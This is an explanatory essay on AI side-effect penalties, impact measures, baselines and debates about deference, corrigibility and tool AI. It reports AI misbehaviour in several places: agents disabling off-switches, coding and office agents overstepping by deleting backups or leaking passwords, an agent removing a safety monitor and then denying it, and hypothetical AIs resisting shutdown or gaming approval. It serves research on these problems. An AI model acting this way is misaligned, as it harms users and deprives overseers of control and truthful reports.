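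$$R_{AUP} = R - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{PENALTY}}{\text{SCALE}}.$$

Here $R$ is the task's reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $R_{AUP}$ is the reward the agent receives after the penalty is subtracted, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The scale keeps the penalty from depending on the size of the numbers in the auxiliary goals.

In the six-square world, let one auxiliary goal pay a point for every time step at which the vase is intact, and let another pay a point for every time step at which it is broken. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, so that a point at every step from now on is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. From the start, the agent's options look like this:

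| | Do nothing | Step onto the vase | Step down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value for the "intact" goal | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Value for the "broken" goal | 8.1 | 9 | 7.29 |
| PENALTY | 0 | 9.9 | 0.81 |
| PENALTY divided by SCALE (18.1) | 0 | 0.55 | 0.04 |

The penalty for breaking the vase is about twelve times the penalty for stepping down to go round it, although one of the two goals favours a broken vase. Stepping down has a small penalty because it takes the agent further from the vase.

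The method penalizes gains in the agent's ability to achieve other goals as well as losses. If it penalized only losses, an agent that expected someone to switch it off could disable the switch without penalty, because staying on would only increase that ability.

Turner and colleagues tested their agent in five small grids. To do well, it had to keep a crate out of a corner, avoid bumping into a person, leave an off-switch alone, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back, and let a pallet reach someone. The full version passed all five tests. An agent with no penalty failed the first three. Relative reachability failed the off-switch test because it penalizes only losses, and the vase test because of its baseline. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass every test if both features were changed. As few as five random auxiliary goals prevented side effects.

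A simpler version, which compared actions only one step ahead, disabled the off-switch. If a goal gives the agent one point for every step it stays on, disabling the switch is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ points in total, or 250 in these tests. Waiting one step and then disabling it is worth almost as much, so the one-step comparison penalized the agent by only 1 point. The full version compared actions nine steps ahead and detected the difference.

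The weight $\lambda$ also must not exceed 1, or the agent will lose points by finishing and so never finish. In these grids, reaching the goal ends the run, so the agent can no longer achieve any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals the scale, which makes the reward for finishing $1 - \lambda$.

### What happened in SafeLife

Grids like these have a few dozen states, while *SafeLife*, a computer game for testing AI agents, has billions. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. Agents earn points for jobs such as building patterns or removing red cells, and the researchers separately measure how much the agents disturb other patterns. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) reports that the first agents trained on the game were good at their jobs but tended to cause large side effects.

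In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained an agent using attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary goal. They got this goal by letting an agent explore at random and training a small network to compress what it saw into one number. In the most chaotic of their four tasks, the resulting agent earned 111 percent of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39 percent of the side effects. In an easier building task, it caused 27.8 percent of the side effects and also earned more than the ordinary agent. It did less well in the other two tasks. When removing red cells, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects, and in a building task with more fragile patterns, it caused 63 percent as many while earning less reward.

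A cruder penalty, for any difference from the starting state, prevented more side effects in two of the three tasks where the surroundings stayed still. In the chaotic task, it usually left the agent wandering without any reward. Under attainable utility preservation, raising $\lambda$ far enough made the agent stop moving.

These experiments showed that a program can avoid some side effects that nobody has described to it. But the researchers still had to define side effects to score the results. They counted disturbed green cells, and counting cells of a different colour would have given different scores.

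### Compared with what?

Every such penalty needs a baseline, and each obvious choice gives the agent bad incentives. One choice is the world's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that includes it. With relative reachability and this baseline, the agent pushed the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, although its task had nothing to do with the food. A more capable AI with the same incentive might stop people from changing anything.

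If the agent's effects are measured against a world in which it never acted, the customer eats in both worlds and the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline also gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

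The same incentive could be far worse with a cancer cure. Many patients would have died without the AI, so a measure with this baseline counts their survival, and everything they go on to do, as the AI's impact. When Filan asks on the podcast how anyone could write all the good consequences of such a cure into the reward, Krakovna agrees that this is difficult and has no good general answer. The AI should clean up the pollution from a power plant it has built, but it should not cancel the extra years of life that come from its cure. Both are later effects of finishing a task, so deciding which to undo requires knowing what the task is for.

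Turner and colleagues proposed comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and Krakovna's team adopted a variant of this baseline. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, and from then on the rescued vase is part of the baseline. By 2021, Krakovna had given up this solution because of a case in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping. The open door immediately becomes part of the new baseline, along with any burglars who will come in through it. The agent is then penalized if it closes the door, because that changes what would otherwise have happened.

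On AXRP, she also points out that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning in a grid but not in the real world. The 2018 paper gives the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing would crash the car. Spilling coffee on the seats makes no difference compared with a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for it. Continuing to follow the road might be a better baseline, but this means deciding in advance what normal, responsible behaviour is in every kind of task.

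Chance adds another difficulty. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a person will walk in and eat the sushi. The agent should leave the sushi alone if the person is coming and should not destroy it if they are not, but averaging over both possibilities gives neither answer. Krakovna's follow-up work solved the problem of interference only for worlds without chance.

### Where human judgment comes back

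People's values can also enter through the description of the world. In the six-square example, the designers decided that a state should include the condition of the vase. If they had left it out, there would have been only six states, and breaking the vase would have carried no penalty. If they had instead also recorded which of four ways the vase was facing, and the agent could turn it, each intact state would have become four, making 20 intact and six broken states. The penalty for breaking the vase would have risen from 5/11 (0.45) to 20/26 (0.77), without any change in how much people cared about it.

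Krakovna recounts an example by the researcher Stuart Armstrong that has the same difficulty. An agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water was ordinary, but the loss could be serious if it was special in some way. A measure of side effects can reflect this only if someone has decided to include the difference between the two kinds of water in the description.

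Random auxiliary goals protect whatever is useful for many purposes, such as working machines. They protect a wedding photograph less well, because it has few uses even though it matters greatly to its owner. Designers could add goals that involve photographs, or give some states more weight than others. The 2018 paper suggests learning such weights from human feedback, because people value some options far more than others. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli describe another approach, which infers people's preferences from the state in which they have left a room. Unbroken vases, for example, suggest that people have been careful not to break them. People then don't have to state their preferences, but the method still depends on what they value.

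Someone must choose the weight of this penalty, as with the penalty for the broom's actions. In the six-square world, the agent breaks the vase when $\beta$ is 0.2 and spares it when $\beta$ is 0.25. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious setting and relaxing it until the agent becomes useful, but a person still has to decide when the agent is useful.

Krakovna's later work explains more directly that side effects matter because people may want to do other things afterwards. A broken vase would not matter if nobody was ever going to use the room again. This fits well with postponing the choice of final values, because the agent keeps options open without having to know which ones people will eventually want. But almost every action closes off some possible future task, so someone still has to decide which tasks are worth protecting.

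### Can a measure be value-free, safe and useful?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued that this problem affects all impact measures. He doubts that any measure can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let an AI do useful work. His example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. If people had valued human superiority at games above almost everything else, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, even though its physical effects would have been much the same. A measure that doesn't depend on values must therefore permit AlphaGo in both cases or forbid it in both.

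Alexander Turner, who led the work on attainable utility preservation, replied by challenging Shah to describe a terrible outcome that has little "objective" impact, meaning impact that matters to agents in general, whatever their goals. A meteor that hits the Earth has objective impact because it ruins almost anyone's plans, while the loss of some pebbles matters only to someone who wants pebbles. If every real catastrophe has objective impact, a value-free measure could prevent catastrophes even if it contained no information about vases or serotonin. Turner did not claim that his method was already safe for advanced AI. He objected to calling the problem impossible when he had spent only about two months on it, and he thought similar pessimism had held back earlier work.

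Turner also argued that his agent would respond indirectly to people's wishes. If it expected people to switch it off after some action, it would be penalized for that action, because being switched off would sharply change what it could achieve. Shah agreed that this helped but thought it captured only part of what people want. An agent that avoids disapproval would still not stop an asteroid, even if it knew that people wanted it to. Shah would also regard the method as a way of learning values if its safety depended mainly on people's disapproval. Turner answered that the method works this way without anyone giving the agent any values.

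Shah admitted that he had not proved his claim. Krakovna largely agrees with him, and says in the interview that a measure both value-free and useful is probably impossible. She still sees a point in impact measures because, even if people had to teach an AI their preferences about side effects, a separate penalty for impact might be easier to inspect than a single reward that combines everything. She is not sure that building such a penalty would be easier than learning human values in general.

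The vase and leaf examples support Shah on everyday damage. Turner's challenge is harder to dismiss for catastrophes, which matter most for postponing the choice of final values. The plan to buy time has a further difficulty because it needs an AI to perform a pivotal act that stops anyone from building a catastrophic AI. Such an act will upset many people's plans, so it has a large objective impact by design. A penalty strong enough to rule out every large impact would rule out this one too. People would have to make an exception, and to do so safely they would need to judge which of the AI's large effects they wanted.

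These judgments are still much smaller than a choice of final values. A designer can decide that an agent should spare vases and close doors without deciding how humanity should use the next million years. The frozen brain is a more worrying case, because whether to protect it depends on what counts as a person, which is one of the questions people hoped to postpone.

### Side effects of language-model agents

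Today's agents mostly run on large language models and work in email accounts and software projects whose full state nobody can list. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) notes that, for this reason, impact measures such as relative reachability had been limited to fairly simple worlds. Overman and Bayati later adapted another impact measure, attainable utility preservation, to language models in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from a panel of AI judges.

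Researchers have also tried penalising particular harms directly. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do favours for one another, some of which damaged an absent team's work. Penalising this damage reduced the share of risky favours that caused harm from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, but it also made the agents less helpful. They granted 70.5 percent of favours, down from 77.5. An automatic check that showed agents what their earlier changes had broken seemed to work better, because they could keep helping in safer ways.

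Most recent work measures side effects and does not try to prevent them. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial and open-source coding agents harmless requests that were easy to overdo. In one case, a user asked the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of some passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the backup.

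The authors also compared prompts that were identical except for a passage stating what the agent had permission to touch. Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped with the passage included, but did so in 17.1 percent of cases without it. The authors warn test designers that an agent can follow a written list without understanding what its user would want. The result is still encouraging for bounded tasks because it suggests that agents often respect written limits, though users rarely write them. Results also depended on the software around the model. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 percent of runs, depending on the model, and the other three programs did so in 5.4 to 27.7 percent.

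*SNARE* (2026) continued this work with a system that adapts its scenarios to draw out such behaviour. About one in five of its harmless tasks led to unauthorised actions. In one, all four agents leaked passwords while moving a database.

Office work shows a similar pattern. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test with 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed every change the user had authorised. A program then recorded the changes an agent made, and any unauthorised change, apart from routine bookkeeping, counted as collateral damage. For example, if a user asks an agent to reply to a customer about an outage and the agent also comments on the internal ticket about it, the comment counts as collateral damage.

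Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of runs. Many of these changes followed ambiguous requests, such as one to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice had sent two emails with that subject. The models were instructed to ask in such cases, but acted anyway 38.8 percent of the time. When the request was clear and the model achieved the user's goal, it made unauthorised changes in 4.1 percent of runs. A rule requiring confirmation cut the damage by 52 to 71 percent for the three models the researchers tried it on, but their task completion rates also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

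This test avoids having to define impact by having people write out the limits of every task, but people still did not always agree. Three outside reviewers looked at a sample of the changes. When they reached a clear majority, it matched the official answer in 72 of 78 cases, but for some other changes there was no majority. When the researchers counted only damage visible to outsiders, the overall rate of side effects fell from 15.2 to 7.6 percent, so half of the measured side effects depended on a decision about which ones mattered.

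On tasks prone to side effects, more capable agents often make the same mistakes as weaker ones. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested agents including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 on 150 coding tasks, each with one check for success and another for a particular harm. In one task, a user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and does not add them again if it runs twice. An agent did this by emptying the first file. On average, the agents completed 95 percent of the tasks, but only 37 percent without causing the harm. These figures do not show how often agents cause damage in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for tasks on which weaker agents had already done harm. The researchers had to write a separate check for harm for each task, since what counts as harmful depends on the job.

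Such checks would be easier to extend to new jobs if AI judges could recognise side effects by themselves. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested this on records of agents doing long computer tasks. GPT-5.5, the best judge at spotting side effects, correctly labelled only 24.1 percent of them, compared with 72.9 percent of the cases in which an agent had misunderstood its task.

*HarvestBench* (2026) concerns a possible side effect that people disagree about. An agent has a job in which it may kill animals, and it can avoid this only by using more fuel. Its instructions never mention the animals. The paper treats an agent's willingness to use the extra fuel separately from what a model says about animals when asked. Whoever sets a limit for such an agent has to decide how much fuel an animal's life is worth.

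## Can the AI rely on people's judgment instead of its own values?

An AI could let people decide which of its effects matter. It could ask them before it acts, or predict their answer and follow it. Stuart Armstrong thinks its builders would still have to teach it human values.

He starts from Yudkowsky's proposed task of putting two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to their cells, though not their molecules. Humans can't do this, so an AI that could would be very powerful. If it also left the rest of the world alone, its builders would have shown that they could direct such power at a limited task. As in the postponement plan, the question of values would come after this safe task. The builders could then ask for something larger, perhaps by telling the AI to act on what moral philosophers would conclude after a thousand years of thought.

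Armstrong argues that the builders could not define a safe task first and leave questions of value for later. Any such AI changes the world, if only because it orders supplies, people know it exists, or tiny disturbances grow. Its builders want it to avoid large or dangerous changes, but deciding which changes are "large" or "dangerous" requires value judgments, just as deciding what was "important" did for the cancer cure. Suppose the AI calculates that its work has put the Earth slightly out of balance, and that this will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, this is a far bigger change than the death of every human. An AI that ranked its effects by the mass they displaced might kill everyone if that helped it rebalance the planet.

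The AI would face more questions of this kind when it finished the job. If it had built microscopic machines to gather materials, it would have to decide whether to let people use them afterwards and, if so, which people.

A commenter thought Armstrong had understated the problem, because an AI might foresee the effects of events as small as a butterfly's wingbeat. If it knew that running a fan for a few minutes would change a hurricane's path, it could no longer leave the weather to luck, as people do. Armstrong replied that people would still be mostly indifferent to some large changes, such as the same weather arriving six days late.

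### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Shah, who doubts that impact measures can work without human values, agrees that a safe AI needs some knowledge of them, but he thinks this is a weak conclusion. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already contained a lot of that knowledge, possibly more than Shah had himself. Needing some knowledge of human values doesn't mean that builders must put in all of them. An AI could act as a well-motivated human assistant would for an employer, which doesn't require a complete account of what the employer cares about.

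Armstrong tested this with a harder case, in which an AI knows that its actions will determine which of two new AI designs people put into use, and either would lead the world into unfamiliar situations. Shah's assistant would tell the employer about both designs, ask which to choose, and offer true and useful information. If it could predict the answers and found that they depended on the order of its questions, it would ask how the employer preferred to be asked. If that did not settle it, the assistant would pick at random or take an average. It would act on its own best guess only when there was no time to ask.

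Shah expects most gaps in an AI's knowledge of values to be unlikely to come up, easy to close by asking, or not very important. His examples are an AI that injects someone with heroin because the person will then want more, and one that guesses someone would rather stay on Earth than explore space and makes this irreversible. An AI that asked first would avoid both mistakes. But Shah's reply works best when people have an answer. If they don't, they could draw lots, but that seems a poor way to choose an AI design that could shape the rest of history.

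The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes holds a similar view and separates what an AI knows about people's values from what it pursues. Suppose Alice hires an assistant. She could ask the assistant to help as much as it can, be very sure to avoid anything she would find catastrophic, and do nothing when in doubt. Or she could ask for ambitious value learning, in which the assistant maximises a formula that captures all her preferences. Byrnes thinks a person could do the cautious job by watching Alice and asking a lot of questions. Getting the formula right would be very hard, and one misunderstanding could be disastrous.

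Armstrong replied that to make Alice a cup of tea safely, an AI would need to know so much about human preferences that it might as well be fully aligned. Byrnes thought this confused the AI's work of learning norms with the engineers' work of making it follow them. An AI could form a concept of widely accepted behaviour by watching many videos, and it would need more videos if the norms were more complicated. But engineers would also have to connect this concept to the AI's motivation, so that it acted only in acceptable ways, and Byrnes thought this step would be equally hard whether the norms were simple or complicated.

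If he is right, ordinary data can give an AI the large amount of knowledge that Armstrong asks for, and the main obstacle is getting the AI to act on it. An AI could correctly predict that people would object to a plan and still carry it out.

Byrnes sketched a design in which an AI accepts a plan only if it resembles "I'm causing destruction", "the supervisor wouldn't like this", and a few similar descriptions by less than 1 percent each. If no plan passes, the AI does nothing, so people must not give it jobs where inaction is dangerous, like driving a car. To avoid permanent paralysis, it would also need a motive to find out whether a doubtful plan was acceptable, for example by asking. Because an AI that wanted permission might word its question to get it, Byrnes would have it send its internal data, which people would examine with tools for reading the system's workings.

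Another commenter objected that if an AI searches for plans that pass a list of written criteria, such as the 1 percent tests, it will find plans that pass them but violate criteria nobody wrote down. The tests can help only if the AI comes up with plans in some other way.

### When the user does not know the answer

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophical problems in AI, gave Shah five cases in which deferring to the user might not be enough.

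The simplest case concerns persuasion. A friend sends you a new moral argument that bears on a decision you are about to make, but your AI suspects that a hostile AI has manipulated the friend and is now trying to manipulate you. Shah suggested that your AI explain its worry and let you decide whether to read the message. Dai objected that unless AIs can tell honest philosophy from philosophy designed to persuade, careless people will fall for such messages and careful people will stop discussing philosophy with anyone. Shah suggested that the AI could point out that persuasive counterarguments exist. Dai replied that people fall for bad counterarguments too, and that friends might stop sending you arguments if they expected your AI to persuade you of the opposite view.

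They also disagreed about how much AI persuasion matters. Shah guessed that AIs failing to do what their users intend was about 100 times as likely to threaten humanity's future as AI persuasion. He accepted a risk of about one in 1,000 for persuasion. Dai put the ratio at between one and five. Shah called his numbers "very fake", but explained that persuasion would become a catastrophe only if people chose to use AI for it, defences failed and the damage was extreme.

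In another case, a user asks an AI for help in becoming more faithful to a religion or a cause. Shah would allow this, perhaps with a warning, because it would not be terrible if only a few people locked in bad values. Dai expected the practice to spread because people in many groups gain status by showing loyalty. Once some members had used AI to lock in their beliefs, others would copy them to keep up. Shah agreed that people would use AI to compete for status but thought most would avoid permanent commitments, partly because the values that earn status keep changing.

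In Dai's third case, a user starts to worry that they are living in a simulation and that whoever runs it will punish them unless they obey. Shah thought the user and the AI should try to resolve this together. Dai feared that an AI might be good enough at mathematics to take the threat seriously but too poor at philosophy to answer it. For example, it might not be able to work out how much the user should care about simulated copies of themselves compared with what they would lose in the real world by giving in. Shah found this combination unlikely because he thought it would be much easier to work out whether to care about a simulation than to discover who was running it and what its operators wanted.

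Bargaining creates a more practical problem. Many AIs might merge into one to coordinate better, with the merged system pursuing a weighted average of their goals. Anyone who wanted to join would have to supply a formula for their values, and anyone who stayed out might fall behind economically or militarily. Shah hoped AIs would find other ways to cooperate. For example, people might receive points in proportion to their resources and spend them to influence particular decisions, without writing down everything they valued. Dai replied that people who were less cautious, or who thought their values were simple, would merge first and might force the rest to follow. Shah admitted this was plausible.

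Finally, someone threatens to create a vast amount of simulated suffering unless the user hands over most of their resources. Shah was unsure what the AI should do and hoped that laws would prevent such threats. Dai said the suffering could happen inside a private computer, so the laws would have to be more intrusive than anything people are used to. He added that people who don't know what they value are easier to threaten. A user who was certain that happiness can outweigh suffering could refuse and use the resources to create enough happy people to make up for the harm, but a user who suspected that only suffering counts would find it much harder to refuse. Shah agreed that in this case full knowledge of human values would give protection that a merely obedient AI could not.

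Asking the user therefore works well in Shah's own examples, heroin and irreversible guesses, where people know what they want or can work it out. It helps less in the last two of Dai's cases, where someone else pressures people who have not yet decided what they value. Postponing that decision exposes them to the pressure for longer.

### Predicting the orders instead of asking for them

Asking people every time also takes effort, as Christiano objected, and the effort could multiply. People would need AI help to answer an AI's questions, and the helpers would have questions too. If every question led to ten more, a single question would lead to 1,000 in the third round.

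In the Arbital debate, he preferred a predicting system he calls an act-based agent, which acts on what people would do, approve of or want in the short term. To show that this need not be more dangerous than asking people, he imagined converting any safe task AI into a "pseudo-genie". When the original AI would consult a person, the pseudo-genie does so with only a small probability. Otherwise it predicts the person's answer and proceeds as if the person had given it.

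Christiano's weak claim was that this machine will not cause a catastrophe unless it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original AI would also have caused a catastrophe. His strong claim was that, if the people involved behave sensibly, an inaccurate prediction can lead to catastrophe only if it is obviously and badly wrong. For instance, he did not expect the pseudo-genie to predict that he would give orders that led to his own death or made him lose control of his machines. He thought it could avoid such errors without a subtle theory of human values. Smaller errors would annoy people but not turn the AI against them. He set aside the case of an AI that thinks it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the human, because it might make absurd predictions.

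Yudkowsky mostly accepted the weak claim, as long as "accurate" meant correct and not just reasonable given the evidence. He illustrated the difference with ten barrels that a person can look into but an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls. The person sees this as a glaring mistake, but any good forecaster would have made it. The barrels stand for questions, including some about value, that an AI cannot answer correctly by reasoning well from what people have said before.

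This is a serious problem for a plan to postpone the choice of final values. If people have not yet worked out what the long-run future should be for, their past answers may be a poor guide to what they will conclude. An AI that kept acting on predictions from those answers could make the choice for them without anyone noticing.

Small errors could also add up. Suppose a supervisor has a 1 percent chance in each round of raising an important objection. An AI that always predicts the most likely response will be right 99 percent of the time and will never predict the objection. If the rounds are independent, the chance that a real supervisor would stay silent for 500 rounds is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 percent. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to answer that a good predictor would notice the growing silence and eventually predict the objection. He still worried about a gradual decline over a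 million simulated rounds, with no particular round in which the objection was due. A person might also answer the hundredth question differently after actually living through the previous 99.

His other objection applied even if the AI correctly predicted what people would approve. An AI that looks for plans people would approve may find one that they would approve by mistake and that kills them. Christiano agreed that this could go wrong if an AI optimised its plans to get past people's objections, but said it should never do so. The pseudo-genie predicts which orders people would give and does not search for ones they would fail to reject.

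Much of the disagreement was about how well an AI could predict people. Christiano thought that people already predict each other far better than his argument needed. Yudkowsky expected most task AIs worth building to predict people unreliably at the most critical moments, when he most wanted real people to answer.

### Is a person easier to describe than a strawberry?

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, questions whether a limited task is easier to start with. Most of the complexity in "put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" is in the word "undesirable". She thinks that "the goals of this agent" may be a more natural idea, with a fairly short mathematical definition. It might then be easier to tell an AI to pursue a particular person's goals than to describe one harmless task.

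Her proposal, PreDCA, treats human minds as programs that the physical universe was running before anyone switched the AI on. The AI would identify the programs that behaved like agents and could have prevented its activation, and infer their goals. Since these are facts about the past, the AI could not change them by manipulating or killing anyone. She acknowledges that it is hard to define which programs are running and which are agents.

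Yudkowsky replied that she would be right if people were as simple as an AI that wants only paperclips, which could easily build another like itself, but that human preferences are harder to extract. Builders would have to collect evidence about those preferences while the AI was weak enough to be safe, then rely on that evidence when the AI was far more capable and faced choices unlike any in it. No signal from the AI's senses could settle what people want, because the people rating its behaviour might be deceived. He considered extracting human preferences much harder than training an AI to be corrigible.

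One of his colleagues at MIRI granted that a limited AI might not be strictly easier to build, but doubted that anyone could get CEV working within a few months or years of the first AGI. The colleague added that if both were rushed and 95 percent correct, CEV would carry a greater risk of enormous suffering than a strawberry AI. Kosoy answered that researchers should do most of the work before AGI arrives. She could imagine an AI learning that people don't want to die and preserving them forever without any sensation, but thought it unlikely.

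The colleague also suggested having the AI think only about a small volume of space and build a machine there, a limit that might need little information about values. A critic objected that an AI that cared only about a one-metre cube could release as much waste heat as a nuclear bomb. The colleague agreed that this would be frightening with an extremely capable AI, but said that if the AI were only slightly smarter than people and worked in Antarctica under close watch, the waste would at least not be designed to escape notice. The colleague did not know, however, how researchers could learn to restrict an AI's thoughts and not just its outputs.

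### Following instructions as the only goal

If an AI is corrigible but also has other goals, those goals may give it reasons to resist correction. In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed making corrigibility the AI's only goal. It would then have no other goal to protect, and if its builders got the goal slightly wrong, it should help them find and repair the error.

Seth Herd makes a similar proposal in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*. His AI's single goal would be to do what its human principal means, and to check first. He compares it to a good employee, who wouldn't increase sales of one product by taking customers away from another. The employee asks before clearing the boss's calendar, even when certain that the boss badly needs a holiday. An employee told to start a European division doesn't spend the whole budget before the boss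 has seen the plan, because that would limit which instructions the employee could follow later.

Herd does not want the AI to aim at being helpful, because it would then have to decide for itself what counts as help. People could give it obviously useful short-term jobs and leave the far future to a long reflection. They could also question the AI about how it interprets commands, and retrain it if they disliked the answers. Herd expects this to work only if AI takes months or years to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

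Following the current order can conflict with following later ones. An AI that cares only about the current order might kill the person who gave it, so that nobody interrupts. If it also cares about future orders, it might take over the world so that it can carry out any order it receives. It would also have a reason to avoid being shut down, since it cannot follow orders when it is off. Herd thinks the AI could help people solve these problems while it is still too weak to do much harm. He could not tell whether his approach would lead to success or disaster. In 2025 he wrote that he had become less confident that it would be easy, but more confident that companies would try it.

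Obedience also makes the outcome depend on who gives the orders. Yudkowsky calls this a moral hazard in the Arbital entry. A sovereign's power tempts people mainly while they are building it, but a task AI's power tempts its users every time they use it. Herd thinks the most likely outcome is that engineers make AI obedient and society then fails to handle it. He fears that vicious people will end up in control, as they often have in history, or that many competing groups will each have an obedient AI.

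### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both want models to use judgment while people stay in control. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) argues that models must understand human intentions and values to deal with situations their instructions don't cover. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the revised Model Spec starts from faithfulness to human intent, followed by harm minimisation, honesty, human agency and care.

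*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that comes close to the dispute about the pseudo-genie. OpenAI wants GPT to consider how users might respond if they had more information or thought for longer. If someone is about to send an angry email, GPT can point out that they may regret it. But GPT must not treat its prediction of what people will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI also warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". The passage is nearer to Yudkowsky's position than to Christiano's, since the pseudo-genie acts on predicted answers as if people had given them.

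The Spec also covers bounded work. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. For long jobs, OpenAI (2025) had already introduced an agreed "scope of autonomy", which sets out the subgoals an agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop and ask. The 2026 version forbids GPT to get around a restriction by delegating the work, as the broom did when it built a second broom.

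Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI also moved the control of side effects from the root level, which no user can change, to a level that users can explicitly override. Another rule stays at root level and requires GPT to treat side effects as real unless told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test or simulation. He wonders why this rule covers only side effects and not everything GPT does. According to Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a new oversight section also requires models to reveal errors and risks and not to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown.

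Anthropic relies more on the model's own values. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is the "final authority" on what the company wants its general-access Claude models to be like, and *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes it as a crucial part of their training. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand the reasons for good behaviour to use good judgment in new situations. In an example given by The Decoder, Anthropic fears that a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns to emotions could teach Claude to care more about following rules than about helping people.

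Even so, Anthropic ranks safety above ethics during the current phase of AI development. Claude should not undermine human oversight, whatever its other values. It may openly refuse a task it thinks is wrong, but it may not use deception or sabotage to resist correction. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* that humanity does not have to get everything about the transition to powerful AI right but must avoid "irrecoverable mistakes". If Claude's values turn out to be wrong, people can still correct them as long as oversight works.

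Neither company promises that its models behave as described. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin notes that a week earlier, OpenAI had reported an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

A critic in an online discussion of *Claude's new constitution* thinks Anthropic is taking a needless risk by giving Claude such ambitious values, because an AI that believes in a greater good might decide to subvert human control for its sake. The critic also argues that if an AI's only job is to follow the day's instructions, a failure to cooperate is a clear warning that people could agree to treat as a reason to stop developing AI. If the AI has complicated values, people cannot easily tell whether it refused because of those values or because it malfunctioned. An AI that only followed instructions would make the warning clearer, but it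 would also send an angry email if told to, without considering whether that was wise.

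## Is an AI that only predicts or advises free of these problems?

An AI that follows instructions still has to judge how to act in the world, whereas a tool AI leaves the acting to people. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tool AI in his 2012 critique of MIRI (then called the Singularity Institute), *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He imagined that MIRI had designed a goal for a superintelligence and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90 percent if MIRI switched the system on, reasoning that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

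He used Google Maps as his example of a safer system. It scores possible routes by distance, likely traffic and similar factors, and displays the best one. If he dislikes that route, he changes the settings and looks at another. Getting him to accept a route isn't one of the software's goals, so it has no incentive to mislead him.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating, from a fixed set of data, which action would score highest on some measure. An agent then carries out that action. A tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what the action would probably cause and which other actions scored well. Wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can make the program explain the action instead of carrying it out. A tool in his sense has no overall aim for anyone to restrain, unlike the agent locked in a box that he thought most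 writing about oracles described.

A tool would also let people put off choosing a goal. It could help them work out which goals were safe, and they could test a goal before giving it to any agent. Some objected that a tool would have to gather data itself. Karnofsky answered that it could recommend what to collect and let people decide. Others thought that an AI that improved itself would inevitably become an agent, but he saw no reason why the process couldn't stop after a set number of rounds and produce a better tool.

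### Advice needs a standard too

Google Maps doesn't need to understand its users deeply because nearly everyone who asks for a route wants the same few things. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, objected that a general adviser has no such ready-made standard, so it needs one criterion for a good plan and another for how to present the plan to a person.

The cancer cure shows why the second criterion matters. A full list of the cure's effects would be too long to read, so the tool has to leave out nearly all of them. If its summary gives the cost and the survival rate but omits a large change in patients' serotonin levels, people may approve a cure they would have rejected. To produce a good summary, the tool needs information about which effects people consider important, just as an agent would. Developers could train the tool until users like its summaries, but users might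 prefer a flattering summary to one that covers the important effects.

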